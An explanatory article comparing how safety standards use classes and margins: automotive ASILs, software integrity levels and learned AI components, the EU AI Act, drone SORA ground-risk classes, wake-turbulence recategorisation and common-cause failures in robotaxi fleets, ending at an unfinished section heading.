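The scores determine an *automotive safety integrity level* (ASIL) from A to D. The standard uses a table to assign the level, but adding the three scores gives the same result. A total of 7 means ASIL A, 8 means B, 9 means C and 10 means D. A total below 7 requires only ordinary quality management.

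Suppose a fault makes a car creep forward in a car park. If the fault scores S2 and E3, and only C1 because almost any driver would press the brake, the total is 6 and the fault needs no ASIL. In a car without a driver, nobody can press the brake. If pedestrians cannot reliably get out of the way either, the controllability score rises to C3, the total is 8, and the same fault needs ASIL B.

None of the scores that determine an ASIL depends on how often the part fails. Exposure measures how often the driving situation occurs, so engineers can set the level before the part exists. In this respect an ASIL resembles a class-level margin. But the level determines how much effort the maker must put into preventing the fault, and it doesn't require the car to keep extra distance from pedestrians.

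### Why software gets a procedure

The permitted rates in these standards apply to hardware that breaks at random. Software doesn't wear out. If a program mishandles 29 February, every copy fails on that date and no other. Safety engineers call this a *systematic failure*, one that follows from a definite cause and can be removed only by changing the design or the process. In principle they could estimate how often users will trigger such faults, but for the highest levels the tests would take far too long.

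Standards prescribe development methods, which become stricter as the level rises. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, has 26 objectives at level D and 71 at level A. At level C, testers must run every statement at least once. At level B, they must also test every possible outcome of each decision in the code. At level A, they must show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself.

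Such work probably prevents many faults, but the standards do not state how many. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) points out that functional safety standards have no metric for how effective their software measures are. A program counts as SIL 4 if its makers followed the SIL 4 procedure, and nobody has shown that such a program fails less than once in 10,000 demands.

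### What happens when the component is learned?

These procedures are poorly suited to learned systems. A neural network runs largely the same multiplications for every input, so testing it on a single photograph can be enough to execute every statement in its code. The behaviour that matters comes from the numbers the network learned, which such a test barely examines.

A table in IEC 61508 lists artificial intelligence for fault correction as "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above. Sovrano and Masetti conclude that the standard practically forbids AI in much critical infrastructure. In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, Braband and Schäbe (2020) read the entry more narrowly, as a warning against systems that reconfigure themselves after a fault. The narrow reading fits the wording better, but permission to use a network doesn't help a maker much without an accepted way to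 show that it is safe.

Adler and Klaes examined this gap in the German research project ExamAI. They considered adding tables of AI measures for each integrity level and found two obstacles. First, the new measures should be as effective as the old ones at the same level, but nobody can check this because the old ones have no stated effectiveness. Second, learned systems perform too poorly. Adler and Klaes put the error rate of models for common classification tasks at between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000, even after developers have applied many good practices. An error rate of 1 in 1,000 would reach only SIL 2.

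That comparison is rough. A car sees a pedestrian in many successive images, so one wrong classification is not necessarily dangerous. But if the network misses the pedestrian in one image, it is more likely to miss them in the next.

Adler and Klaes recommend *assurance cases* instead of new tables. These are structured arguments like the safety cases of UL 4600. The IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, also recommends alternative safety arguments to fill the gap. Such an argument lets an assessor see why each measure should work in a particular product. The disadvantage for third parties is that each product has its own argument, and arguments are much harder to compare than levels or distances.

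### Technology classes and usage levels

The international standards bodies made a more systematic attempt in the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, which India has adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It classifies AI in two ways. The *technology class* depends on whether engineers have methods to show that it is safe. In Class I, existing safety standards are enough. In Class II they are not, but engineers can identify additional methods that close the gap. In Class III, no known methods are sufficient. The *usage level* depends on what the AI does:

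| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety system and can make automated decisions |
| A2 | Works inside the safety system but makes no automated decisions, for example in diagnostics |
| B1 | Helps to develop the safety system, and the resulting function can make automated decisions |
| B2 | Helps to develop the safety system, and the resulting function makes no automated decisions |
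| C | Is not part of the safety function but can affect it indirectly |
| D | Is not part of the safety function and is isolated so that it cannot affect it |

Engineers can apply existing standards to any technology at level D. At all other levels, Class II needs additional requirements, and the report offers no solution for Class III.

One product can contain components of several classes. The software libraries that carry out a network's calculations may be Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III. The distinction between Classes II and III matters most, but it is a matter of judgement, and two competent assessors could disagree about whether the available methods are good enough for a robot's vision system. The scheme sets no failure rates. Its main use is to stop makers from assuming that an old standard covers a new technology.

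A successor that will set requirements, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in preparation. BSI, the British standards body, says it is needed because existing general standards do not comprehensively cover AI in safety-critical systems. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, an entry in the German standards catalogue, lists the part containing the requirements as a project that began in February 2025. Comments on a committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains the examples, closed on 11 April 2026.

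### A failure budget or a simple checker

Braband and Schäbe, who work for Siemens Mobility and the testing company TÜV Rheinland, propose treating an AI's errors as random failures that count towards the limit for its safety integrity level (SIL). In their example, a system sorts objects into "left" and "right" by a single measurement, and mistaking a left object for a right one is dangerous. At SIL 1, the system may fail in at most 10% of demands. They allot half of this to the hardware and half to the AI.

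If the measurements of left objects follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, and the system calls everything above a threshold z "right", the probability of a dangerous error is

α = 1 − Φ((z − m)/σ)

The engineer has only estimates of m and σ from a sample, so the calculation uses a pessimistic bound for each. If each bound has a probability γ of not being pessimistic enough, the AI stays within its share when

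α + 2γ ≤ 0.05

Braband and Schäbe choose α = 0.025 and γ = 0.0125. The threshold must then be about 3.6 measured standard deviations above the measured mean with a sample of 20 left objects, but only 2.1 with a sample of 2,000. This is a true margin, but it is specific to each system and shrinks as the maker gathers evidence.

The method assumes a normal distribution and a sample that represents future use, and Braband and Schäbe call the example academic. The mathematics, they note, becomes complicated even for one measurement, and a camera image contains millions.

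They suggest a guard like those that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. The guard is a simple conventional checker that meets the required SIL and blocks dangerous decisions, so the AI itself needs no SIL. For a delivery robot, the checker might read the wheel sensors and cut the power above a fixed speed, regardless of the network's output. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) develops a similar idea for cars, using a monitor generated from formal specifications to keep the AI's output within a safe range.

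An AI's failure rate can still affect safety when a checker screens its commands. Suppose the checker fails to stop one dangerous command in 1,000. If the AI issues a dangerous command every 1,000 hours, one gets through every million hours. If an update makes the AI issue them ten times as often, one gets through every 100,000 hours. TR 5469 accounts for this in its example of level C, which is an AI that changes how often a safety system has to act.

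Engineers can avoid the problem by assuming that the AI constantly issues dangerous commands and requiring the checker alone to meet the hourly failure limit for its SIL. They then don't need to estimate how often the AI fails, which is also the appeal of a class-level margin. But this works only for dangers that a simple device can recognise, such as excessive speed.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 requires of carmakers

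The car industry has had its own AI specification since December 2024. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, adapts two existing standards to AI: ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which covers systems that work as designed but not well enough. Its introduction states that detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk are not possible, because AI has too many applications and changes too fast. Makers must instead build an assurance argument for each project.

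According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), developers begin with the assurance argument and the safety requirements for the AI, then turn to data and the model. The specification also covers testing, safety analysis and monitoring on the road, including periodic reviews of the argument and renewed approval after retraining, which one-off certification lacks.

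*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) says that makers may also need to adjust the requirements if the AI cannot meet them. Confining the car to easier roads leaves pedestrians no worse off, but only relaxing the permitted error rate exposes them to more risk.

ISO/PAS 8800 leaves the hazard analysis to other standards. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises it for assuming that someone has already converted the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI. For cars that drive themselves while the driver does something else, the paper argues, existing standards do not provide that conversion. An engineer may know how many deaths per billion hours are acceptable but not how many pedestrians the camera may miss. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) also finds ISO/PAS 8800's solutions incomplete for large language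 models in vehicles.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers far more than machines that can hit people. It divides AI systems into four categories:

- prohibited practices, such as some forms of social scoring;
- high-risk systems, which must meet detailed requirements;
- systems with transparency duties, such as chatbots that must identify themselves as AI;
- everything else, which the Act leaves largely unregulated.

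(General-purpose models have separate rules and a code of practice.)

Under the EU AI Act, a system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product or because its use is listed in Annex III. The National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples of listed uses. A provider finds the category from the system's intended use, without calculating the probability or severity of harm.

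Under the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep technical documentation, allow for human oversight and achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy. They must also state how accurate the system is. The Act doesn't set an acceptable failure rate or a safety margin.

Most of these duties do not apply directly to cars, trains and aircraft. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that only a few of the Act's articles cover these products, and that their own safety laws are meant to incorporate the requirements.

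The same amendments, in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties, which will now apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated). Soares (2026) reports in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* that systems already on the market by those dates need not comply unless their makers significantly modify them, which critics say rewards companies for releasing risky products early.

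Under the Act, a change is a "substantial modification" only if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance or the intended use. A planned update may therefore need no new assessment, even if it changes the system's failure rate.

### Are the Act's categories too crude?

A hiring tool that wrongly rejects one good applicant in ten falls into the same category as one that wrongly rejects one in 1,000. Both carry the same duties, so applicants get no extra protection from the less accurate tool. Providers can decide for themselves that a system on the list poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task.

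Elsewhere in the Act, providers check their own compliance for most Annex III uses, with biometric systems the main exception. Sovrano and Masetti contrasted the Commission's original proposal, under which providers filled in a form for an EU database, with IEC 61508, under which engineers quantify the risk and an outside institution assesses the result. The contrast somewhat overstates the standard's rigor, since its numbers do not cover software, but an outside assessor has less reason than the provider to overlook a fault.

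Other critics, such as Raposo (2026) in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, think the Act already demands too much of high-risk systems. Raposo also considers the amendments largely cosmetic, since they mostly bought time. Both groups of critics can be right, because a provider may have to produce a great deal of documentation without anyone having decided how often its system may fail.

The best argument for the categories is that regulators can apply them before any failure data exist. If regulators waited for a reliable error rate, people would be unprotected during the first years of use, when the makers know least. Classifying a system by use requires only a description of its purpose. The provider writes that description, so it is easier to manipulate than a robot's weight, but promotional and sales materials also count under the Act. A company can't easily advertise a tool for hiring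 and then claim it is meant for something else.

The categories could also carry more precise requirements. Under the Act, a high-risk system is presumed to comply if it meets the official European standards, and those standards could set error limits or safety margins for particular uses. According to the European Parliament, the first of these standards appeared in October 2026. It covers quality management in companies that provide AI systems.

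## How do drone rules use classes to protect people on the ground?

Drone regulators already set detailed requirements by class. The *Specific Operations Risk Assessment* (SORA) classifies a planned flight by the drone's size and speed and the number of people beneath it. The drone's own failure record does not affect the class, which largely determines how much the operator must prove before taking off.

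The Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems (JARUS), a group of aviation regulators, set out the current version of its drone risk assessment method, version 2.5, in *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024). SORA covers the "specific" category of flights, which are riskier than those in the "open" category but don't need the full certification of a crewed aircraft. The UK's version took effect on 23 April 2025 (Mortimer, *Publication of CAP722B Edition 5, UK SORA AMC/GM and RPC AMC/GM*, 2025). The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adopted its own in September 2025. Its *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) describes SORA as an acceptable means of compliance, meaning a recognised way to satisfy the law but not the only one.

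The target is fewer than one death per million flight hours among third parties on the ground. It excludes people involved in the flight, because they are supposed to have given informed consent. JARUS chose the figure so that drones would pose no more risk to bystanders than crewed aircraft do. According to the UK CAA's *AMC1 to Article 11 Conducting a UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment*, the regulator is still working with JARUS to update the accident data and validate the underlying assumptions. The target also puts no limit on total deaths. A thousand drones that each fly eight hours a day would fly 2.9 million hours a year, so they could kill almost three people a year and still meet the target.

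### Finding the ground risk class

The operator looks up the *ground risk class* in a table:

| People per km² | Up to 1 m and 25 m/s | Up to 3 m and 35 m/s | Up to 8 m and 75 m/s | Up to 20 m and 120 m/s | Up to 40 m and 200 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled area, no bystanders | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Under 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Under 50 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Under 500 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
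| Under 5,000 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Under 50,000 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Over 50,000 | 7 | 8 | not covered | not covered | not covered |

The column to use is the first that fits both the drone's size and its top speed. The row to use is the one for the most crowded part of the area at risk. A drone 2.5 metres across with a top speed of 30 m/s, flying over an area with 400 people per km², is in class 5. Top speed means the highest speed the designer allows, not the speed planned for the flight, because flying more slowly may not shrink the area that a crash affects.

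Classes this broad include some very different flights. The same drone over 60 people per km² is also in class 5, although a crash there is much less likely to hit anyone. The boundary at 250 grams is also sharp. A drone that weighs 250 grams or less and flies no faster than 25 m/s is in class 1 wherever it flies, but a drone one gram heavier is in class 6 over a city with 40,000 people per km².

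### Why ten times as many people adds one class

The table follows from a simple calculation. If everyone whom a falling drone strikes dies, then

expected deaths per hour = λ × A × D

Here λ is the number of times per hour that the operator loses control, A is the area struck in a crash, and D is the population density. JARUS counts any crash, any unplanned termination of a flight and any exit from the approved airspace as a loss of control. To meet the target, the operator needs

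λ ≤ 10⁻⁶ / (A × D)

Suppose the example drone strikes an area of 25 square metres, or 0.000025 km². This is an illustrative figure.

| People per km² | Expected deaths per crash | Highest permitted rate of losing control | Ground risk class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.001 | once in 1,000 hours | 4 |
| 400 | 0.01 | once in 10,000 hours | 5 |
| 4,000 | 0.1 | once in 100,000 hours | 6 |
| 40,000 | 1 | once in a million hours | 7 |

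If there are ten times as many people on the ground, the operator may lose control only a tenth as often, which raises the class by one. The classes therefore form a logarithmic scale. Moving one column to the right, to the next larger size of drone, also raises the class by one wherever bystanders are present. This is the expected increase if each size of drone strikes roughly ten times the area of the one before.

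Of the three quantities, only λ depends on the drone's reliability. In replies to comments on its guidelines, EASA describes the area struck as an intrinsic characteristic of the drone, which doesn't change with the level of assurance the operator provides. A regulator can therefore work out the harm per crash before the first flight and use it to determine how rare crashes must be.

### Credits for protecting people

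An operator can lower the class by reducing the number of people whom a crash would harm. JARUS recognises four kinds of measure:

- sheltering, where people are under roofs that the drone is not expected to break through (1 or 2 points);
- restrictions on the operation, such as flying when fewer people are about (1 or 2 points);
- observing the ground and avoiding people during the flight (1 point);
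- softening the impact, for example with a parachute (1 or 2 points).

Each point represents a risk reduction of about 90%. With one point for sheltering, the example drone moves from class 5 to class 4, as if it were flying over 40 people per km² instead of 400. But on a warm Saturday, a fifth of the residents might be in their gardens, and sheltering would then reduce the risk by only 80%.

The credit also depends on *robustness*, which is the lower of two ratings, one for how well the measure works and one for how certain the authority can be that it does. An excellent parachute backed only by the operator's declaration has low robustness and normally earns no points.

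### From class to assurance level

The operator then assesses the risk of hitting a crewed aircraft. There are four air risk classes, from *a*, where such encounters are extremely rare, to *d*, where they are common. Together, the air class and the ground class that remains after any credits determine the *specific assurance and integrity level* (SAIL):

| Air risk class | Ground class 1 or 2 | Ground class 3 | Ground class 4 | Ground class 5 | Ground class 6 | Ground class 7 |
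|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
| b | II | II | III | IV | V | VI |
| c | IV | IV | IV | IV | V | VI |
| d | VI | VI | VI | VI | VI | VI |

Flights above class 7 belong in the certified category. In air class b, the example drone is at SAIL III with the sheltering credit and SAIL IV without it.

The SAIL determines how robustly the operator must meet 17 safety objectives, which cover areas such as crew training, maintenance, radio links and the drone's design. At SAIL III, only the objective on operating procedures requires high robustness, and the operator need not show that essential components meet an airworthiness design standard. At SAIL IV, four objectives require high robustness, and the airworthiness standard applies at low robustness.

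The step from III to IV matters even more in the EU. According to EASA, national authorities may collect design evidence that consists mostly of declarations up to SAIL III. At SAIL IV, the designer needs a verification report from EASA, and at SAIL V and VI, a type certificate, the kind of design approval that airliners have. One point for sheltering can therefore determine whether EASA examines the drone's design.

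The sheltering credit may make no difference in Britain. The UK version, as first adopted, uses the same ground table but has its own flowchart for air risk, which initially puts all flights in uncontrolled airspace in class c, even below 500 feet. In JARUS's table, class c gives SAIL IV with or without the credit. The credit would matter only if the operator first lowered the air class, for instance by keeping the drone within sight. The UK CAA scheduled an amendment to its version for 1 October 2026.

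### Buffers on the ground

SORA also requires the operator to draw a *ground risk buffer* around the airspace where the drone may fly. An out-of-control drone should come down inside this buffer. Under the simplest rule, the buffer is as wide as the drone's flying height, so a drone flying at 100 metres needs a 100-metre buffer. This is a class-level margin, like the delivery robot's two metres, because the width depends on height and not on how often the drone fails.

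The rule assumes that a drone falls at an angle of 45 degrees or steeper. Without air resistance, an object moving horizontally at 30 m/s would travel 135 metres in the 4.5 seconds it takes to fall 100 metres. Air resistance shortens that distance, but a fixed-wing drone gliding down at 10 degrees from the same height would land 567 metres away. Operators can propose a different buffer width, and they may need a wider buffer to meet stricter containment requirements.

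People may live inside the buffer. The operator includes them when looking up the population density, so the class reflects the people a crash could reach, but the buffer does not keep the drone away from them.

The *adjacent area* lies beyond the buffer and is where the drone might end up if it flew out of control. It extends as far as the drone can fly in three minutes at top speed, but always between 5 km and 35 km. For the example drone, that is 5.4 km. JARUS uses the average population density there instead of the highest, because a runaway drone could go in any direction.

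The operator must show, to a low, medium or high standard, that the drone can be contained. At SAIL III, the low standard is enough for the example drone if the adjacent area averages fewer than 50,000 people per km² and no outdoor gathering within one kilometre exceeds 40,000 people. At SAIL II, it is enough only up to an average of 5,000 people per km². Operators must do more to contain a drone when there is less assurance that it will stay under control.

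### What changed between versions 2.0 and 2.5?

Version 2.0 described places in words such as "sparsely populated", while version 2.5 uses numbers. This is the main change, and the underlying mathematics is the same in both versions, according to EASA. *A Parametric Comparison of JARUS SORA 2.0 and 2.5 Ground Risk Models* (del Estal Herrero, Apter and Hristozov, 2025) compares the two versions cell by cell and finds that the effects on individual flights can be large. The example drone, when flown out of its pilot's sight, moves from class 4 under version 2.0 to class 5 under version 2.5. Version 2.0 gave it the same class over any area with fewer than 500 people per km², while version 2.5 divides such areas into three bands.

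They conclude that classes are generally higher in version 2.5, but their tables support this mainly for drones that stay within sight. Excluding crowds and the densest areas, the class for these drones rose in 20 of 30 combinations of size and density and fell in four. For drones out of sight, it rose in eight and fell in 12. Part of the rise for drones within sight comes from a change in how the class is calculated. Version 2.0 gave them a lower class from the start, whereas operators now have to claim the one-point reduction for observing the ground.

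The increase can still have serious consequences for an operator. In one example, a multicopter less than a metre across flies over a city with up to 50,000 people per km². Its class rises from 4 to 6, and its SAIL from II to IV.

Del Estal Herrero and colleagues, who all work for drone companies, suggest letting operators claim more credit for brief exposure until the industry matures. This would ease the transition, but bystanders would have less protection in the years when operators have the least experience. They also recommend keeping SORA 2.0 available for a few years. Norway allowed six months, with new applications under the old version accepted until 31 March 2026 (CAA Norway, *Overgang til SORA 2.5*, 2025). Norwegian permits last two years, so some flights may follow version 2.0 into 2028.

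### Do detailed maps exaggerate the danger?

The new numbers have caused a dispute about the size of cells in population maps. For flights up to about 150 metres high, JARUS suggests cells of at least 200 by 200 metres. Before EASA adopted the scheme, Cernan, Denele and Markert, of the consultancy Egis and the drone operator FlyingBasket, objected that small cells make the countryside look crowded. A lone house with five residents gives a 200-by-200-metre cell a density of 125 people per km² (5/0.04), compared with 5 per km² in a one-square-kilometre cell. Because SORA uses the highest density in the area at risk, one such house can put a three-metre drone in class 5 and at SAIL IV, whereas the same flight was at SAIL III under version 2.0.

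One proposal is to average the most crowded cells with their eight neighbours. If the surrounding cells are empty, the density at the house falls to 14 people per km², and the flight drops one class. Averaging would be optional because it raises the density when the neighbouring cells are more crowded, so operators could use it only when it helped them.

The objection is strongest for a drone that is only passing through. Suppose its route crosses 100 cells and only one contains a house. The average density along the route is 1.25 people per km², and the expected number of deaths is a hundredth of what the highest density implies. The objection is much weaker for a drone that hovers over the house to deliver a parcel or flies past it every day. Using the highest density protects the people who live in the house, and the empty fields around them don't reduce their risk.

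Under JARUS's rules, operators can submit better data if a map is wrong, and they should smooth maps finer than the suggested cell size. But 200 metres is already the suggested size for low flights, so smoothing does not help in the case of the lone house.

Dronedesk's *SORA population density calculations*, a software company's blog post, says that JARUS addresses the problem directly in an annex. The annex describes a circle in which a failing drone could land, with a radius of

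r = z / tan(30°)

where z is the drone's height. At 110 metres the radius is 191 metres, and five people in that circle amount to 44 per km², which is just inside the "under 50" band. At 100 metres they amount to 53, which is just outside it. Cernan and colleagues acknowledge that the annex discusses map resolution but say it contains no solution that an operator could apply directly.

When EASA adopted the scheme, it also addressed maps that understate the risk. Census maps count people where they live, so they can overstate the risk near a farmhouse but show shopping and industrial areas as nearly empty, even when a car park there is crowded. EASA therefore notes that authorities may assign such areas a higher density. If an operator then shows that far fewer people are present at the time of the flight, the authority may grant more than the usual two points for operational restrictions.

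### Could a learned navigation system qualify?

EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) says that the SAILs translate the highest permitted rate of losing control into requirements for design, production, staff and operations. JARUS describes the SAIL itself as "not quantitative". When an operator meets the objectives, the authority infers that loss of control will be rare enough. The UK CAA explicitly assumes that an application made under the method meets JARUS's target. As with software integrity levels in other industries, following the procedure does not by itself demonstrate the rate.

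An operator could feasibly demonstrate the rate by flying at the lower levels. The figures below are for the example drone, with its assumed 25 square metres, at ground classes 4 to 7. The test lengths come from the 3/p rule for 95% confidence.

| SAIL | Highest permitted rate of losing control | Flying time without a loss of control | Time needed by ten drones flying eight hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
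| III | once in 1,000 hours | 3,000 hours | 5 weeks |
| IV | once in 10,000 hours | 30,000 hours | 1 year |
| V | once in 100,000 hours | 300,000 hours | 10 years |
| VI | once in a million hours | 3 million hours | 100 years |

A drone that navigates with a neural network could plausibly pass the test for SAIL III, and perhaps for SAIL IV if its maker did not change the software for a year. These levels are easier to demonstrate than the targets for cars because few people are underneath the drone. The test conditions would have to match those of later flights. For SAIL V and VI, a maker would need a very large fleet or another kind of evidence.

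Neither regulator sets a separate class or safety objective for learned systems. JARUS states that its method applies to "all levels of automation", but EASA omits that sentence from its list of what the method covers. JARUS refers operators to further guidance when a drone at SAIL II has novel or complex features with very limited operational experience, which would describe many learned navigation systems.

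Containment can make up for some of this uncertainty. A simple device that cuts the motors at the boundary can protect people outside the buffer however the network fails, if the device has its own reliable way to track the drone's position. It does not protect people directly below the approved route, whose safety depends on how rarely the drone comes down.

The risk to people on the ground also depends on where a failing drone comes down. The formula λ × A × D assumes that the drone is no more likely to land on people than on empty ground. This is reasonable for a broken motor but may be wrong for a camera-guided drone that misidentifies a picnic blanket as its landing pad. If such errors made one crash in ten fatal instead of one in 100, the operator would have to lose control one-tenth as often to meet the same target, a difference equivalent to one ground risk class.

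## What goes wrong when members of a class differ or fail together?

A class-level margin is the same for every member of a class, although the members need different amounts. Let r(i) be the smallest margin that makes member i acceptably safe, and let m be the margin that the standard sets. Members with r(i) above m are too dangerous even when they comply with the standard. If F(m) is the share of members that need a margin of m or less, the share that remains too dangerous is 1 − F(m). When r(i) is below m, member i gives up m − r(i) of distance, time or strength unnecessarily.

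Suppose a class contains 10,000 delivery robots, and the distance each needs to keep from pedestrians follows a normal distribution with a mean of 1.5 metres and a standard deviation of 0.3 metres. If a robot is 0.6 metres wide, a pedestrian takes up 0.5 metres, and the robot must keep m metres between them, it can pass only where the pavement is at least m + 1.1 metres wide.

| | Margin covers 95% of robots | Margin covers 99.9% of robots |
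|---|---|---|
| Margin | 1.99 m | 2.43 m |
| Robots not covered | 500 | 10 |
| Average unneeded distance per covered robot | 0.53 m | 0.93 m |
| Narrowest pavement for passing someone | 3.1 m | 3.5 m |

The extra 44 centimetres protect people near 490 more robots, but all 10,000 robots then have to wait for pedestrians on pavements between 3.1 and 3.5 metres wide.

At high coverage, the margin depends heavily on the few robots that need the most room. Suppose 1% of the robots have a brake fault and need about four metres, with the same standard deviation. The margin that covers 95% barely changes, from 1.99 to 2.02 metres, but covering 99.9% now takes 4.4 metres. An inspector who measured 50 robots at random would have a 60% chance of finding no faulty ones, and would then have no reason to suspect that the larger margin was necessary. Once the regulator knows about the fault, a brake test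 that removes the faulty robots from the street is much less burdensome than keeping 9,900 sound ones 4.4 metres away from everyone. If the difference is permanent and easy to observe, the regulator can split the class instead.

### How aviation split its classes

Aviation has done this with *wake turbulence*, the spinning air behind an aircraft's wings, which can roll the aircraft that follows. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far enough apart for the wake to weaken, and for decades the distance depended on weight categories. Under the American rules, one Heavy aircraft had to stay four miles behind another. AIN's *FAA Recategorizes Wake Turbulence Separations* (2014) explains that this distance is appropriate for a Boeing 767 behind a larger 747 but unnecessary for a 747 behind a 767. The right distance depends on how strong the leading aircraft's wake is and how well the following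 aircraft withstands it.

In the 2010s, American and European authorities moved to six categories. The next table compares, in nautical miles, some of the older distances set by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) with those of the European scheme, RECAT-EU.

| Following aircraft | Aircraft ahead | Old distance | RECAT-EU distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 767 | Boeing 747 | 4 | 4 |
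| Boeing 747 | Boeing 767 | 4 | ordinary radar spacing, usually 2.5 or 3 |
| Airbus A320 | Boeing 777 | 5 | 4 |
| Airbus A320 | Boeing 767 | 5 | 3 |
| Light aircraft | Airbus A320 | 5 | 5 |
| Light aircraft | Boeing 747 | 6 | 7 |

Under the old categories, an A320 had to stay farther behind a 767 than necessary, while a light aircraft could follow a 747 too closely. Scaling all the distances up or down would have corrected one error and worsened the other.

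Flying's *Revised Wake Turbulence Categories Increase Airport Capacity* reports that the shorter distances increased capacity by 15% at Memphis, FedEx's main hub, and were expected to increase it by an average of 7% at other airports. In Europe, the safety case was based on a quantified assessment of wake risk for pairs of aircraft, and an ICAO working paper notes that EASA agreed to it. According to the UK Civil Aviation Authority, each air traffic service must also prepare a safety case for its own local conditions.

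This evidence supports the new distances better than a good accident record could, because wake accidents are too rare for a record to show whether a distance is safe or slightly too short. But shorter distances leave less room for mistakes, which NLR's *Wake Turbulence Separation Recategorization* lists among the potential hazards of the American scheme. A pilot who comes half a mile too close uses up an eighth of a four-mile gap but a sixth of a three-mile gap.

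EUROCONTROL (2022), which coordinates European air traffic, has since published distances for individual pairs of aircraft types, and for some frequent pairs these are another half a mile or a mile shorter. Finer divisions quickly increase the number of distances to justify. Three categories make nine ordered pairs, six make 36, and 100 aircraft types make 10,000. By the 3/p rule, engineers need 3,000 landings without a dangerous wake encounter to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one landing in 1,000 leads to one. Testing every pair separately would take 27,000 landings for three categories, 108,000 for six and 30 million for 100 types.

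They need far fewer because weight, wingspan and speed largely determine the strength of a wake, so engineers can learn something about one aircraft from measurements of another. Someone still has to collect the facts about every type. EASA's *Assignment Of Aircraft Types To RECAT-EU Wake Turbulence Categories* (2022) runs to 86 pages.

Splitting a class of learned systems is harder than splitting aircraft by wingspan. A regulator could group delivery robots by the vision model they use, but nobody has a formula that predicts from a model's size or design how often it will overlook a wheelchair, so the regulator would have to test each group largely from scratch. A robot's vision model, unlike an aircraft's wingspan, may also change from one month to the next.

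### Why are software fleets harder?

Software also makes failures less independent. Suppose 10,000 vehicles each have a one-in-a-million chance of failing in any hour. The expected number of failures is 0.01 per hour, whether the vehicles fail separately or all fail for one shared reason, which engineers call a *common-cause failure*.

| | Separate failures | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures per hour | 0.01 | 0.01 |
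| Standard deviation of failures per hour | 0.1 | 10 |
| Average time between incidents | 100 hours | 114 years |
| Vehicles that fail in a typical incident | 1 | 10,000 |

A standard that limits only the average failure rate treats two fleets with the same rate as equally safe, even if cars in one fail separately and 10,000 cars in the other fail at once. But 10,000 simultaneous failures can do much more than 10,000 times the harm of one. One stalled car delays the traffic behind it, while thousands stalled at once can block ambulances across a city.

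Shared causes also weaken the evidence from large fleets. If 10,000 vehicles each run for 300 hours without a failure, they accumulate three million vehicle-hours. By the 3/p rule, this supports a failure rate below one in a million per hour if the vehicles fail independently. For a cause that stops them all at once, such as a faulty server, the fleet has provided only 300 hours of evidence, which supports a rate below one in 100 per hour. More vehicles help when the danger depends on local conditions, because a larger fleet encounters more of those conditions.

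Something close to the case in the second column happened in Wuhan on 31 March 2026, when about 100 robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in traffic. Police reported no injuries, according to the AI Incident Database, but some passengers were stranded until help arrived. iFeng's Chinese-language commentary *A hundred days since Apollo Go broke down in Wuhan* (2026) mentions several rear-end collisions and a passenger stuck on an elevated road for almost two hours. It attributes the stoppage to a lost connection to Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a rule that made the cars stop where they were. That explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. Police suspected a system fault, and Baidu had not commented on the cause when The Straits Times published *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* in April.

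If the commentary is right, the safety measure was the common cause. Stopping is often best for a single car that has lost its connection, but 100 cars stopping together on main roads create a new hazard for everyone behind them. The same commentary describes a draft Chinese standard that would require cars to use their on-board systems to handle a lost connection. This would remove one shared cause, but every car would still run the same on-board software.

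A power cut had a similar effect on Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, in San Francisco in December 2025. When the traffic lights went dark, many cars stopped and asked remote staff for help, and the staff could not keep up. According to GSMinfo's Ukrainian-language summary of a Fast Company investigation, there were nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or longer that day. One car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, and workers had to move about 60 cars by hand.

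These invented figures show how planning for the average leads to such a shortage. Suppose 800 cars each ask for help once every ten hours, and each request takes three minutes. That keeps four people busy on average, and if the requests are independent, a staff of ten is enough more than 99% of the time. But if a power cut makes every car ask within the same hour, the company needs 40 people. The staff of ten has a safety factor of 2.5 over the average load, which covers chance variation in independent requests but not an event that affects every car at once.

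### One defect in every vehicle

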